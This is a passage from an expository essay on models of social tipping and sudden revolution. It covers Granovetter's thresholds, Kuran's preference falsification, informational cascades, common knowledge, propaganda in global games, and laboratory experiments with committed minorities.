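This finding depends heavily on people never joining early. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) allows a small chance that somebody joins before enough of their contacts have, and long ties then speed up complex contagions too. On the street, house 3 would eventually join after seeing only one marcher, and the march would continue. In a large network, the chance of joining early only has to be well above one divided by the square root of the population, which is one in a thousand for a million people.

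### Can anyone observe a threshold?

A modeller who can choose the thresholds freely can reproduce almost any outcome after the event. Granovetter accepted that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. He compared them with demand curves, which show what a consumer would buy at every price, although economists observe purchases at only a few prices. He suggested inferring a person's threshold from how many others had acted before them, then looking for traits that predict it.

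David Dozier tested a threshold model in his 1977 doctoral thesis, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. According to Granovetter's summary, he used 18 villages to work out how a woman's characteristics predicted her threshold, then forecast the outcome in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than standard methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many of its forecasts were almost exactly right. However, some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period he was forecasting, which makes the success less impressive.

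The order in which people adopt a behavior is an unreliable guide to their thresholds. A woman who adopts after thirty others may have been waiting for them, or she may have adopted because a clinic opened that month. Granovetter concedes that the model is of little use where most people would act, or refuse to act, regardless of what others did. People opening umbrellas in a shower, for example, are mostly responding to the rain. The model also fails if people join at one level of participation and leave at a higher one, as a rioter might if he feared that a very large riot would bring reprisals.

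Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, tried to explain where thresholds come from. They divide a population into A people who will certainly act, C who might, and the rest, who never will. If R(t) is the number acting in round t, then

R(t+1) = A + C × F(R(t))

Participation can therefore settle anywhere between A and A + C, which avoids the original model's tendency to predict almost nobody or everybody.

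They then simulated 100,000 people with an average of ten random contacts each. Everyone who might act joined as soon as more than a fifth of their contacts had. In one set of runs, 56 percent were willing to act in principle. When fewer than about 5 percent were certain to act, hardly anyone else joined, but above that level almost all the willing did. When the threshold was half of a person's contacts instead of a fifth, there was no cascade.

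In each simulation by Wiedermann and colleagues, everyone followed the same rule, but their thresholds, measured against the whole population, varied widely. Someone who joined late may have been at the edge of the network rather than more reluctant than others. The simulations give a reason to expect the variety that Granovetter assumed, but the modeller must still choose what share of a person's contacts must act before that person joins. Wiedermann and colleagues suggest using surveys to estimate how many people would be willing to act, but they had not yet tested the model against a historical case.

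Thresholds may also change. Granovetter expected them to differ between situations and assumed only that they often hold steady long enough for a crowd's behavior to settle. The arrival of police, for example, might raise most people's thresholds but lower those of a few who want a confrontation.

Macy and Evtushenko dropped the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their version, a person becomes more likely to join as participation approaches his threshold, and may later leave. Someone whose threshold is ten points above current participation has about a 12 percent chance of joining in any round. With this change, all their crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical spread reached full participation within about 25 rounds, whereas three-quarters had failed to do so when people followed their thresholds exactly.

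On average, this randomness has the same effect as widening the spread of thresholds from 12.2 to about 15, well above the critical value of 12.22. A population that looks safely below the critical value when its thresholds are fixed may therefore be above it if people are slightly inconsistent.

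## Kuran's model of sudden revolution

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given, whereas Kuran's 1989 model derives each person's threshold from a trade-off between the benefits of being on the popular side and the discomfort of pretending. Because the model separates these two motives, Kuran could ask which changes can bring a government down suddenly and which can only create the conditions for its fall.

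### One person's choice

In the model, political opinions lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the government fixed at 0 and the opposition fixed at 1. Each person has a private preference x on this line but must publicly support one side or the other. For simplicity, Kuran assumed that staying independent is never the best choice.

*Reputational utility* is whatever people gain from being known supporters of a side, such as friendship, a sense of importance or safety from punishment. It rises with that side's expected support. *Integrity utility* is the satisfaction of being honest, and it falls as a person's public position moves away from x. If Se is the opposition's expected support, then

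value of supporting the government = R₀(1 − Se) + N(1 − x)

value of supporting the opposition = R₁(Se) + N(x)

where R₀ and R₁ are the reputational utility each side offers and N is integrity utility.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose the reputational utility of siding with either camp rises in proportion to its support, from zero points if nobody supports it to two if everyone does. Complete honesty is worth one point and complete dishonesty nothing. Nadia's private preference is 0.8, so she strongly prefers the opposition. If she expects it to have 20 percent support, siding with the government gives her 1.6 points for reputation and 0.2 for integrity, a total of 1.8. Siding with the opposition gives her 0.4 and 0.8, a total of 1.2, so she continues to support the government in public. Her threshold is 35 percent, where both choices are worth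 1.5, and she changes sides if she expects the opposition to have more support than that. Someone with a private preference of 0.2 would have a threshold of 65 percent.

Neither total depends on which side would govern better. Kuran assumed that people ignore this when they choose a side, because one person has almost no influence on the outcome. The economist Gordon Tullock had built a theory of revolution on the same assumption, but he left out integrity. In his theory, people join the opposition as soon as they would benefit, even if they privately detest it, so the theory can't easily explain why some of the Shah's supporters held out much longer than others.

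The *threshold function*, x(Se), gives the private preference at which a person would be exactly undecided, for each level of expected support. Everyone with a higher x joins the opposition. With the invented numbers, x(Se) = 1.5 − 2Se. When expected support is below 25 percent, the threshold is above 1, the highest possible private preference, so nobody supports the opposition in public, however badly they want it to win.

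### From one person to a country

The other half of the model is the distribution of private preferences, g(x), which is the share of the population with private preferences above x. Actual support for the opposition is then

S = g(x(Se))

The country is in equilibrium when actual support for the opposition, S, equals expected support, Se. In Kuran's opening example, everyone expects the opposition to have 70 percent support. That expectation is enough for people with private preferences above 0.5 to support it publicly, but they make up only 20 percent of the population. People then lower their expectations, fewer join, and support shrinks to zero.

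This is Granovetter's equation with his single curve split in two, so we can tell whether people are holding back because of what they want or because of the consequences of saying it.

Kuran weighted S and g by influence because he was trying to explain who holds power. In a country of 1,000 people, 50 officers and officials might have 60 percent of the influence. If all 50 change sides, the opposition has 60 percent of the weighted support, although 95 percent of the population still publicly backs the government. That would count as a revolution under his definition, which requires a sudden shift of more than half the weighted support. Each of the 50 has as much influence as about 28 ordinary people, so an opposition could win over whole villages and hardly move the curve.

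### Six versions of the same country

Kuran drew the two curves in six positions. The table gives the resulting levels of opposition support as a percentage of the weighted population. "Less costly" means any change that makes opposing the government more attractive compared with supporting it.

| Case | Conditions | Status quo | Tipping point | Other stable outcome | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
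| A | Most people lean towards the government, and opposing it is costly | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| B | As A, but private opinion has moved towards the opposition | 0 | 50 | 80 | 0.30 |
| C | As B, but opposition has become less costly | 0 | 20 | 100 | 0.80 |
| D | As C, but opposition has become less costly still | 100 | none | none | 0 |
| E | As C, but private opinion has moved further | 0 | 15 | 100 | 0.85 |
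| F | As A, but opposition has become much less costly | 5 | 25 | 100 | 0.75 |

Private preferences are the same in cases B and C, but the tipping point is 50 percent in B and 20 percent in C. Suppose a rumour convinces everybody that the opposition has 40 percent support. In case B, this is below the tipping point, so fewer than 40 percent come forward. People then lower their expectations, and the opposition ends up with no public support. In case C, 40 percent is well above the tipping point, so more than 40 percent come forward, which encourages others until everyone publicly supports the opposition.

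Kuran's measure of *revolutionary potential* combines the size of the possible revolution with the difficulty of starting it. He took the distance from the status quo to the other stable outcome, subtracted the distance from the status quo to the tipping point, and divided by the largest possible shift, which is 1 here:

Case B: (0.8 − 0) − (0.5 − 0) = 0.3

Case C: (1 − 0) − (0.2 − 0) = 0.8

The status quo cancels out, so revolutionary potential is the gap between the tipping point and the final outcome, which is the part of the shift that happens by itself. In case B, somebody has to raise expected support by 50 points to gain another 30. In case C, raising it by just over 20 points brings in the other 80.

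The measure is not a probability. A score of zero means that a revolution is impossible in case A, but in case D it means that the old status quo has disappeared, so a country that reached these conditions with no open opposition would already be in the middle of a revolution. As with the two versions of the office, a visitor could not tell cases A, B, C and E apart.

### Three ways to move a country

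A rise in expected support for the opposition can start a revolution, but only if the conditions are already right. A jump of just over 20 points is enough in case C, whereas in case A even a belief that everyone supports the opposition would fade. Revolutionary leaders direct much of their effort at changing expectations. According to Kuran, Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that his rule would soon end. To do this, a leader only needs to sense that many people are hiding their discontent, not to know the distribution of private preferences.

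A change in reputational rewards can prepare a revolution or start one. The opposition might obtain foreign money to help its supporters, or the government might become less willing to punish them. Between cases B and C, such a change lowers the tipping point from 50 to 20 percent. In case D, the change is large enough to start the cascade without a rumour or a rally. Opposition leaders can also change the rewards themselves, by offering companionship at prayer meetings or by threatening people who stay loyal to the government.

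Kuran thought that weaker repression helped to start the French and Iranian revolutions. In Iran, the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, hoping to head off pressure from the American president, Jimmy Carter. These measures were popular, but they also made it safer to oppose him. In Russia in February 1917, the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and many of their replacements were new recruits who sympathised with civilians. People queuing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers, idle soldiers and Women's Day marchers then filled the streets of the capital on the same day, and the dynasty fell within four days. These examples fit the model well, but Kuran did not compare them with governments that eased repression and survived.

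Weaker repression may also have very little effect. In case F, opposing the government carries much lower penalties than before, but most people still privately prefer the government. Open opposition rises from zero to 5 percent and stops there. An even larger change in rewards could still produce a revolution, because people would eventually join a side they disliked.

In Kuran's account, a change in private preferences can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. Between cases C and E, private opinion shifts until a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, wants exactly what the opposition wants. The tipping point falls from 20 to 15 percent, yet open opposition remains at zero. Kuran used this to criticise theories that trace revolutions directly to misery or disappointment. He cited a study by the sociologists David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no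 correlation between discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

### What persuasion can and cannot do

Persuasion works on private preferences, so it might succeed completely without any visible result. In the invented example, suppose a campaigner converts the entire country, raising everyone's private preference to 1. If nobody expects anyone else to speak up, staying loyal is still worth two points and joining the opposition only one, so everyone keeps publicly supporting a government they privately oppose. A campaigner who judged the results by open support would conclude that the campaign had failed.

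The conversions still affect what happens next, because everyone's threshold is now 25 percent and any event that raises expected support above that level will bring out the whole country at once. Lowering the threshold further would require a change in the rewards, not more persuasion.

Kuran's claim that persuasion cannot start a revolution by itself depends on how much reputation a person loses by dissenting alone. Suppose full support is worth only half a point of reputational utility instead of two. A fully converted person who expects to be alone now gets half a point for staying loyal and a whole point for being honest, so she speaks up without waiting for anyone. In a country like this, persuasion could start a cascade, and some of the change in opinion would be visible from the beginning. The model therefore predicts a long silence followed by a sudden shift only where the penalty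 for speaking up alone is large enough to deter even committed opponents.

### Why the shift is hard to reverse

Restoring the old conditions after a cascade may not bring back the old government. Suppose a government in case B relaxes its repression until the country reaches case D, and open support for the opposition rises to 100 percent. If somebody then restores the original rewards and punishments, the tipping point returns to 50 percent, as in case B. But support now starts at 100 percent, above the tipping point, so it falls only to 80 percent instead of returning to its original level of zero.

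Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2018), in *Coupled catastrophes*, describe the same behaviour with an equation that also covers collapsing fish stocks and financial crises. If p is the level of protest and a stands for slowly changing conditions, then

dp/dt = −p³ + p + a

A calm country stays calm as a rises until a passes about 0.38, when p jumps to a much higher level. Calm returns only if a then falls below about −0.38. Between those two values, the country stays in whichever state it was already in, calm or revolt. Unlike Kuran's diagrams, the equation also distinguishes the speed of changes in conditions, which can take years, from that of protest, which responds almost at once.

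New rulers may still have reason to worry, because they cannot tell which of their supporters privately prefer the old order. Kuran suggested that this is why revolutionary governments often turn on people who helped them into power. Iran's new rulers executed or imprisoned thousands who had risked their lives in demonstrations against the Shah. But many of them had wanted a different revolution, so the new rulers may have repressed them as known rivals rather than out of fear of hidden ones.

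### What the model leaves out

Several objections concern the model's assumptions that opinions lie on a single line and that people choose between two sides. Michaeli and Spiro (2017), in *The dynamics of revolutions*, point out that in such models the people who hate the regime most always protest first. In Egypt in 2011, however, moderate liberals and conservatives started the protests, and the regime's harshest critics, the Muslim Brotherhood and the Salafis, joined last.

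In their model, people choose how far to dissent as well as whether to. Suppose the punishment for expressing an opinion is the square of its distance from the government's position, and the discomfort of hiding one's views is the square root of the distance between what a person thinks and what they say. A moderate 0.25 units from the government would face a punishment of about 0.06 for speaking honestly and a discomfort of 0.5 for staying silent, so he speaks. A radical 4 units away would face a punishment of 16 for full honesty and a discomfort of 2 for silence. He does best by expressing an opinion only about 0.13 units from the government's, which makes him sound milder than the moderate. He speaks his mind only once punishments have fallen to about a ninth of their original level.

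The order in which people join the opposition in Kuran's model comes partly from his assumption that everyone faces the same rewards and values integrity equally. If radicals had more to lose than moderates, they could join later, even with only two sides to choose from. Michaeli and Spiro also object that models with two choices cannot explain how popular policies start revolutions. This objection holds for policies that only make people like the government more, but not for relaxed repression, which is popular and also makes opposition safer, as Kuran argued about Iran.

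Leon and Tena-Sanchez (2016) also object to the shared reward functions and to the idea that people calculate the best choice. They replace Kuran's citizens with simulated people who differ from one another and follow rules of thumb.

Another difficulty is that the government in the model does not respond as its support collapses. Kuran defended this by arguing that the collapse happens too quickly for a government to change its position credibly. The Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his former ministers, but nobody would have believed him if he had suddenly promised to rule by Khomeini's principles. This defence is reasonable for the final weeks, but it does little to justify the assumption for the preceding years, when a government has time to adjust its punishments or buy support. Later models include more government responses. Barbera and Jackson, for example, examine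 how much a government must redistribute to avoid a revolution, as well as the effects of propaganda and counter-demonstrations.

Kuran's ordinary citizens also act alone, although he gave leaders an important part in changing expectations, opinions and rewards. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models one way an organised group might change expectations. A small vanguard uses violence to make people believe that hostility to the government is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly will not, so the vanguard's existence does not determine whether a revolution is possible.

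A larger crowd might also discourage people from joining. A student who hears that a million people will march may decide that the march doesn't need her. Kuran ruled this out by assuming that people ignore their effect on the outcome and that larger movements always offer better rewards. Where many people reason like the student, the crowd would grow more slowly as it got larger.

### How much citizens know about one another

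Everyone in Kuran's model has the same estimate of the opposition's support. In *When do institutions suddenly collapse?*, Lustick and Miodownik (2020) turned his theory into a computer simulation in which each citizen knows about the behaviour of only part of the population, a part they call the citizen's "zone of knowledge".

Cascades were rare in their simulations but swept through most of the population when they occurred. The size of people's zones strongly affected the chance of a cascade. The zones of "early followers", who join soon after the first protesters, mattered considerably more than the influence of the first protesters themselves. In the office with the Monday meeting, how much of the office Ben and Carla could see would matter more than how forcefully Anna complained.

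As with thresholds on networks, seeing only part of the population can make a person easier or harder to recruit. Someone with a threshold of 20 percent will join if he sees two of his ten neighbours protesting, but if he sees none, he will stay at home even when 500 people are protesting across town.

*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) simulates a norm that a few fanatics support and almost everyone else privately opposes. The norm never spread when everyone could see everyone else, because the fanatics were too small a share of the population. It could spread when people saw only their immediate neighbours, because a few fanatics can dominate a neighbourhood. Limited knowledge can therefore help build a false consensus as well as break one.

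Makowsky and Rubin (2011), in *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, seem to have found the opposite, that wider networks make cascades easier. They placed 1,600 simulated citizens on a grid and, after 20 rounds, made some of them care more about expressing their real opinions. The further citizens' networks reached, the fewer people this shock had to affect before the system tipped. Centralising power reduced the amount of change after a shock in societies with short-range networks but increased it in those with long-range networks.

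Every citizen in this simulation had eight contacts, whatever his reach. He chose the people whose public behaviour was closest to his own private views. With the shortest reach he had only eight neighbours to choose from, so he had to take them all, but with the longest he had 80. Wider reach helped dissenters to find one another, but nobody learned more about the population as a whole.

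## What people learn from seeing a crowd

In Kuran's model, a large crowd draws in onlookers because it makes open opposition less damaging to their reputations. Crowds can also influence people for other reasons. Suppose Irena, a nurse who has never protested, sees 5,000 people march past her hospital. She may think that fewer colleagues will now shun her if she joins, which is Kuran's reason. She may infer that the government is worse than she had thought, since so many people have found reason to march. Or she may decide that there are now enough protesters to win.

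In principle, tests on Irena could distinguish these reasons, which can be called reputation, information and coordination. Only information changes her private preference, so only information would change her vote in a secret ballot the next day. Reputation would stop mattering if she could march in a mask. Coordination would still matter if she wore a mask, but not if she thought the march could not change anything. In a real march, all three can lead her toward the same choice.

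### When people ignore their own evidence

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the simplest version of the theory of informational cascades, which isolates the effect of information by assuming that nobody fears punishment or gains from being in the majority. To put it in political terms, suppose a government is either honest or corrupt, with equal probability. Each resident has one private piece of evidence, such as how an official treated a relative, and it points to the truth 70 percent of the time. Residents declare for or against the government one at a time. They hear earlier declarations but not the evidence behind them, and each wants only to be right.

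Olga's evidence points to corruption, so she puts the chance of corruption at 70 percent and declares against the government. Piotr can work out what her evidence was. If his own also points to corruption, Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicts the evidence, gives a chance of corruption of

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84

If his evidence points to honesty, it cancels hers and leaves the chance at 50 percent. He then tosses a coin.

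Suppose Piotr also declares against the government, but Rosa's evidence points to honesty. She knows that he may have tossed a coin. He would have sided with Olga 85 percent of the time if the government were corrupt (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 65 percent of the time if it were honest (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). Her chance of corruption is therefore

(0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7) = 0.57

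Rosa declares against the government, contrary to her own evidence. She would have done the same if her evidence had pointed to corruption, so the next resident learns nothing from her declaration. He faces the same choice she did and also declares against the government, as does everyone after him.

After two declarations, there is a 59.5 percent chance that a correct cascade has begun and a 19.5 percent chance that a wrong one has. In the remaining 21 percent of cases, Olga and Piotr disagree, their evidence cancels, and Rosa is in the same position Olga was. The share of wrong cascades is therefore 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7 percent. Olga alone would have been wrong 30 percent of the time, so a city of a million people is only slightly more accurate than she is. If just 25 residents voted in secret on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

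The figure of one in four depends partly on Piotr flipping a coin when his evidence conflicts with Olga's. If he trusts his own evidence instead, only 15.5 percent of cascades are wrong, which is why Bikhchandani and his co-authors argue that a little overconfidence can help a group. A slightly better-informed first speaker can make wrong cascades more common. If everyone knows that Olga's evidence is 71 percent accurate, Piotr always follows her, and 29 percent of cascades are wrong.

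Informational cascades break easily because everyone in them knows how little evidence they rest on. After a thousand declarations against the government, the only public evidence is still what Olga and Piotr said, which makes corruption 75 percent likely. Suppose an auditor, who is also right 70 percent of the time, reports that the government is honest. The chance of corruption falls to 57 percent. The next resident whose own evidence points to honesty puts that chance at 36 percent and declares for the government. People are using their own evidence again, and they may settle on the opposite view.

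Even the possibility that the facts have changed can be enough to make a group reverse its behaviour. In an example from the same survey, a hundred people have made the same choice when there is a 10 percent chance that the facts are redrawn at random. The right choice changes only 5 percent of the time, but the group reverses its behaviour a little over 9 percent of the time.

In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that conformity based on punishment becomes harder to break the longer it lasts, and that a small shock breaks it only if people are already near a tipping point. Informational cascades, by contrast, always bring people close to that point. An auditor's report might therefore end a loyalty that people had copied from one another, but it would do little to change the behavior of people who already believed the worst and were afraid to say so.

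The extreme result also requires residents to have only a few options. If they could express finer degrees of support, their choices could reveal even small differences in their evidence, and later residents could learn from them.

### Who turned out

Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) models crowds whose members do reveal what they know. People have private information about the status quo and can protest at some sacrifice to themselves, and a political leader judges their discontent by the size of the protest. Some extremists protest regardless of what they have learned, to manipulate the leader. The leader therefore learns nothing from their presence, or from the absence of people who would never protest.

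Suppose a town of 1,000 has 100 militants who always march, 300 residents who never do, and 600 moderates who march only if the government has treated them badly. A good government has mistreated a tenth of the moderates, and a bad government has mistreated half. Turnout is 160 under the good government and 400 under the bad one, so anyone who knows the town's makeup can tell which government it has. In another town, with 340 militants, 60 people who never march, and the same 600 moderates, 400 marchers would indicate a good government. People can therefore learn from a crowd's size only by comparing it with the number they expected to march anyway.

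This gives moderates a disproportionate effect on what others believe. According to Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2011), this influence also makes marching worth the burden for a moderate who could leave it to others. In Kuran's model, by contrast, a militant and a moderate with equal influence add equally to open support.

The leader in Lohmann's model wants roughly what the median voter wants, so the leader has reason to learn from a protest. A dictator who wants only to stay in office may learn just as much and not act on it. The information can still change what other citizens think, and Lohmann interprets the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989–91 this way in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*. She calls the process an informational cascade, although in her account turnout reveals hidden information, whereas Rosa's declaration concealed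 what Rosa knew.

### Knowing that others know

People may all know that the government is bad, and know that others think so, yet stay at home because they are not sure that the others will come out. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, describes millions of people who would each march if a million others did. To get them to march, an organiser has to make the plan common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

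Chwe's *Rational Ritual* gives the example of two friends on a crowded bus. An acquaintance on the pavement calls to them to join her. Getting off together is worth 6 to each friend, staying on the bus is worth 4, and getting off alone is worth nothing. Each will therefore get off only if they think there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will too.

In one version, each friend is equally likely to be awake or asleep. Both happen to be awake, have heard the call and want to get off, but Vera is facing away from Milan, so she gives him only a 50 percent chance of being awake. Getting off is worth at most 0.5 × 6 = 3 to her, so she stays on the bus. Milan can see that she is awake, but he knows that she can't see him and will stay, so he stays too. If they were facing each other, they could both get off.

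People who hear a government critic speak in public can see one another listening, which they could not do if the critic wrote privately to every household. Chwe applies this idea to footbinding in China, where parents feared that a daughter with unbound feet would not find a husband. Reformers had families pledge in public not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom had lasted more than a thousand years, and it collapsed within a generation. Parents needed assurance about other families, so the pledges did not need to include new information about footbinding itself.

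In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, Arias (2018) tested the effect of publicity with a radio soap opera against domestic violence in a village in southern Mexico. Attitudes to violence against women changed among people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but showed no significant change among those who heard it on a CD at home. According to EGAP's *How Media Influence Social Norms*, hills and valleys determined which homes the loudspeaker reached, so part of the comparison relies on those homes being otherwise similar to the rest. The result also doesn't separate coordination from concern for reputation, since a man who knows that his neighbours heard the programme may only be anticipating their disapproval.

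### How citizens judge a government's strength

Common knowledge makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it. Vera and Milan could face each other and still both stay on the bus because each expects the other to stay. Global games, models that economists also use for bank runs and currency crises, can predict a single outcome by assuming that each person sees the situation slightly differently.

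A government's strength here means the share of citizens who must rise against it before it falls. If everyone knows that the strength is 50 percent, they might all expect an uprising and join it, or all expect none and stay home, and either expectation would prove correct. In a global game, each citizen instead has a slightly different, imperfect estimate of the strength, perhaps because one has seen soldiers looking bored and another has seen them drilling. People with very low estimates rise because they think the government is about to fall anyway. People with slightly higher estimates expect them to rise and so join in, which gives people with still higher estimates a reason to join too. Similar reasoning works downwards from people who think the government is unbeatable and stay home. The result is a single cutoff, with people whose estimates are below it rising and those whose estimates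 are above it staying home.

Suppose people will rise only if they see at least a 25 percent chance of success, and each person privately estimates the government's strength, meaning the share of citizens who must rise to topple it. A citizen whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff for rising can't tell whether most other estimates are above or below hers, so every turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely to her. A government with a strength of 75 percent would fall in a quarter of those cases, which is just enough to make her willing to rise. Governments weaker than that therefore fall, and stronger ones survive. This prediction breaks down if a public event gives everyone the same, sufficiently precise information, because both outcomes can become possible again for the same government.

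Edmond added a government that knows its own strength and can pay to exaggerate it through the media. The citizens in his model are fully rational, want the truth, and know that governments exaggerate, but he found that the propaganda can still work.

In his simplest case, each point of exaggeration costs the same. If citizens' estimates are typically off by 10 points, his equations lower the dividing line from 75 percent to 34 percent for a suitable cost. A government with a strength of 34 percent makes itself look like one with 62, and only about 5 percent of citizens rise against it. Citizens can't just subtract the exaggeration, because every government between 34 and 62 percent exaggerates by just enough to look like 62, so the right correction could be anything from zero to 28 points.

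Citizens also fail to correct for propaganda because each has to decide alone. If they could pool their estimates and act as one, they would correct for it, at least where larger exaggerations cost disproportionately more.

Better estimates can leave citizens worse off. If the typical error falls from 10 points to 5, the dividing line drops again, to about 20 percent, because the estimates cluster tightly around the inflated average and a small exaggeration lifts almost all of them above the cutoff. Propaganda can also backfire when estimates are very poor and large exaggerations require disproportionate resources. More governments then fall than if they could credibly promise not to exaggerate.

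Edmond distinguishes the quantity of information from its reliability, meaning how hard it is for the government to manipulate. When more information helps a government, more reliable information hurts it, and in his simplest case a given percentage change in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same change in quantity. He uses this to explain why Nazi Germany subsidised cheap radios, which 70 percent of households owned by 1939, and why the internet might weaken a government that radio had strengthened. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since nobody has measured the quantity or reliability of information in either one.

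The conclusions also depend on what citizens can see. In Edmond's model they see only the exaggerated total. He notes that a similar model can again have several outcomes if people receive separate signals of the government's strength and of its efforts. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, studies a policymaker who can take an early step to make an attack less appealing. When citizens' private information is poor, signalling this way helps a policymaker in a strong position and harms one in a weak position.

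### If part of the crowd is fake

Suppose somebody had paid 4,000 of the 5,000 marchers Irena saw. If she never finds out, the fake crowd can influence her through reputation, information and coordination. Even a single fake supporter can have a large effect if she declares early enough. In the cascade example, suppose the government is honest and someone secretly pays Olga to declare against it. The chance that the residents end up wrongly opposing it rises from 25 to 74 percent, or from 16 to 41 percent if they trust their own evidence in a tie. If everybody knows Olga took money, Piotr ignores her and the advantage of paying her disappears.

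The theories disagree more when people know that a crowd is partly fake. In Lohmann's model, Irena would subtract the paid marchers, as she would subtract militants, and treat the event as a march of 1,000. In Edmond's model, she would try to subtract them but could still be misled, because she wouldn't know how many were paid. The same problem arises with automated accounts that pose as supporters online. Doubt about the number can also harm honest protesters, since onlookers may discount moderates who weren't paid to come.

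Exposing the payments might matter less when Irena is worried about her reputation. If the paid marchers would still report her or refuse to serve her in their shops, she has reason to fear them whatever they privately think. When she wants to coordinate with her neighbours, her choice depends on what she expects them to do, as with the radio announcements in a coup. She may know that most of the marchers took money and still join the next march if she thinks her neighbours were taken in. Telling each neighbour privately about the payments could leave all of them expecting the others to march. An announcement in the square would be more likely to keep them at home, because each would know that the others had heard it too.

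## Experiments that try to tip a group

Paid marchers and sincere militants both keep marching whatever everyone else does. People who hold to one position in this way form a *committed minority*, and the smallest such minority that can win over the rest of the group is the *critical mass*. Researchers cannot rerun a revolution with slightly more militants to find out how many it needed, so they have built small artificial societies in which they control the size of the minority, or have told people something new about their neighbours and recorded how those people then acted.

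### Committed minorities in the laboratory

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, a computer paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. People saw only their partner's answer and did not know how large the group was, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

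Confederates of the researchers, whom the other members could not identify, then began to enter a different name, such as "Mary", in every round. In five of the groups, confederates made up at most 21 percent of the members, and by the end an average of 6 percent of the others were using the new name. In the other five, confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and 72 to 100 percent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the number of confederates differed by one, and the new name caught on only in the group with more.

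The experimenters had predicted a tipping point of about a quarter by assuming that each person uses whichever name they have heard most often in their last 12 rounds. This rule, described in the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), correctly predicted about 80 percent of people's choices.

Suppose a fifth of a group is committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one. By chance, about 0.4 percent of the others will have heard the new name in at least seven of their last 12 rounds, so they switch. If a quarter is committed, 1.4 percent switch. These converts then use the new name themselves, so others hear it more often. The extra exposure produces few further converts when a fifth is committed, and the old name survives, but when a quarter is committed, each wave of converts produces another. In simulations of large populations, the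 new name takes over once the committed share passes 24.2 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the rule. If people remember only their last four rounds, a minority of just over 10 percent is enough, but if they remember 100, it takes 40 percent. If they like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10 percent is enough. Centola and his co-authors say they do not expect 25 percent to be a universal value.

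The critical mass also depends on how long the game lasts. In the model, any committed minority eventually wins, because its members never switch back and a unanimous change can't be undone. A minority below the critical mass would take impractically long to win. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed agents who could move around a network. In many of their set-ups the minority always won eventually, so they measured how long it took instead.

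In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups whose members came to want a change, whereas players in the naming game had no reason to want a new name. The researchers used no confederates. They divided 1,020 people into 54 artificial societies, most with 20 members, who chose blue or green in every round. At first, everyone earned more by choosing blue. If two people paired at random chose different colours, each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the society choosing the other colour. The first people to abandon blue therefore paid the most. Over time, more members began to earn a higher reward for green, until all of them did. Everyone knew how quickly this was happening.

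If b is the extra reward for choosing the colour a person prefers and p is the maximum penalty, then

tipping point = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

A reward worth 14 percent of the maximum penalty gives a tipping point of 43 percent, and one worth 54 percent gives 23 percent. Some people will move before the tipping point because they think their example will bring the change forward. If someone expects to bring it forward by g rounds, her threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + g) × b/p, where b/p is the reward as a share of the maximum penalty. She will go first if she expects to bring the change forward by at least one round in a society with a tipping point of 23 percent, or by more than six rounds in one with a tipping point of 43 percent.

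Andreoni and his co-authors predicted that societies would abandon blue if the tipping point was below about 35 percent and keep it if the tipping point was much higher. They were right in 96 percent of the societies. Those who moved first tended to dislike conformity more and to be more willing to take risks. When members set the penalties themselves, they set them too high, which kept blue in place.

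A society could therefore go on choosing blue after every member preferred green. Members knew roughly how many had changed their preference, so ignorance of other people's preferences can't explain this. Each was waiting for somebody else to pay the early penalties. In Kuran's account, revealing hidden discontent makes dissent safer, but these societies had little hidden discontent to reveal. Measures that gave members a common understanding of the benefits of change made them more likely to abandon blue.

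### Why a naming game is a weak model of a regime

The naming game shows that real people, not just simulated ones, can respond abruptly to a slightly larger minority. It is much weaker evidence about how large a minority must be to bring down a government.

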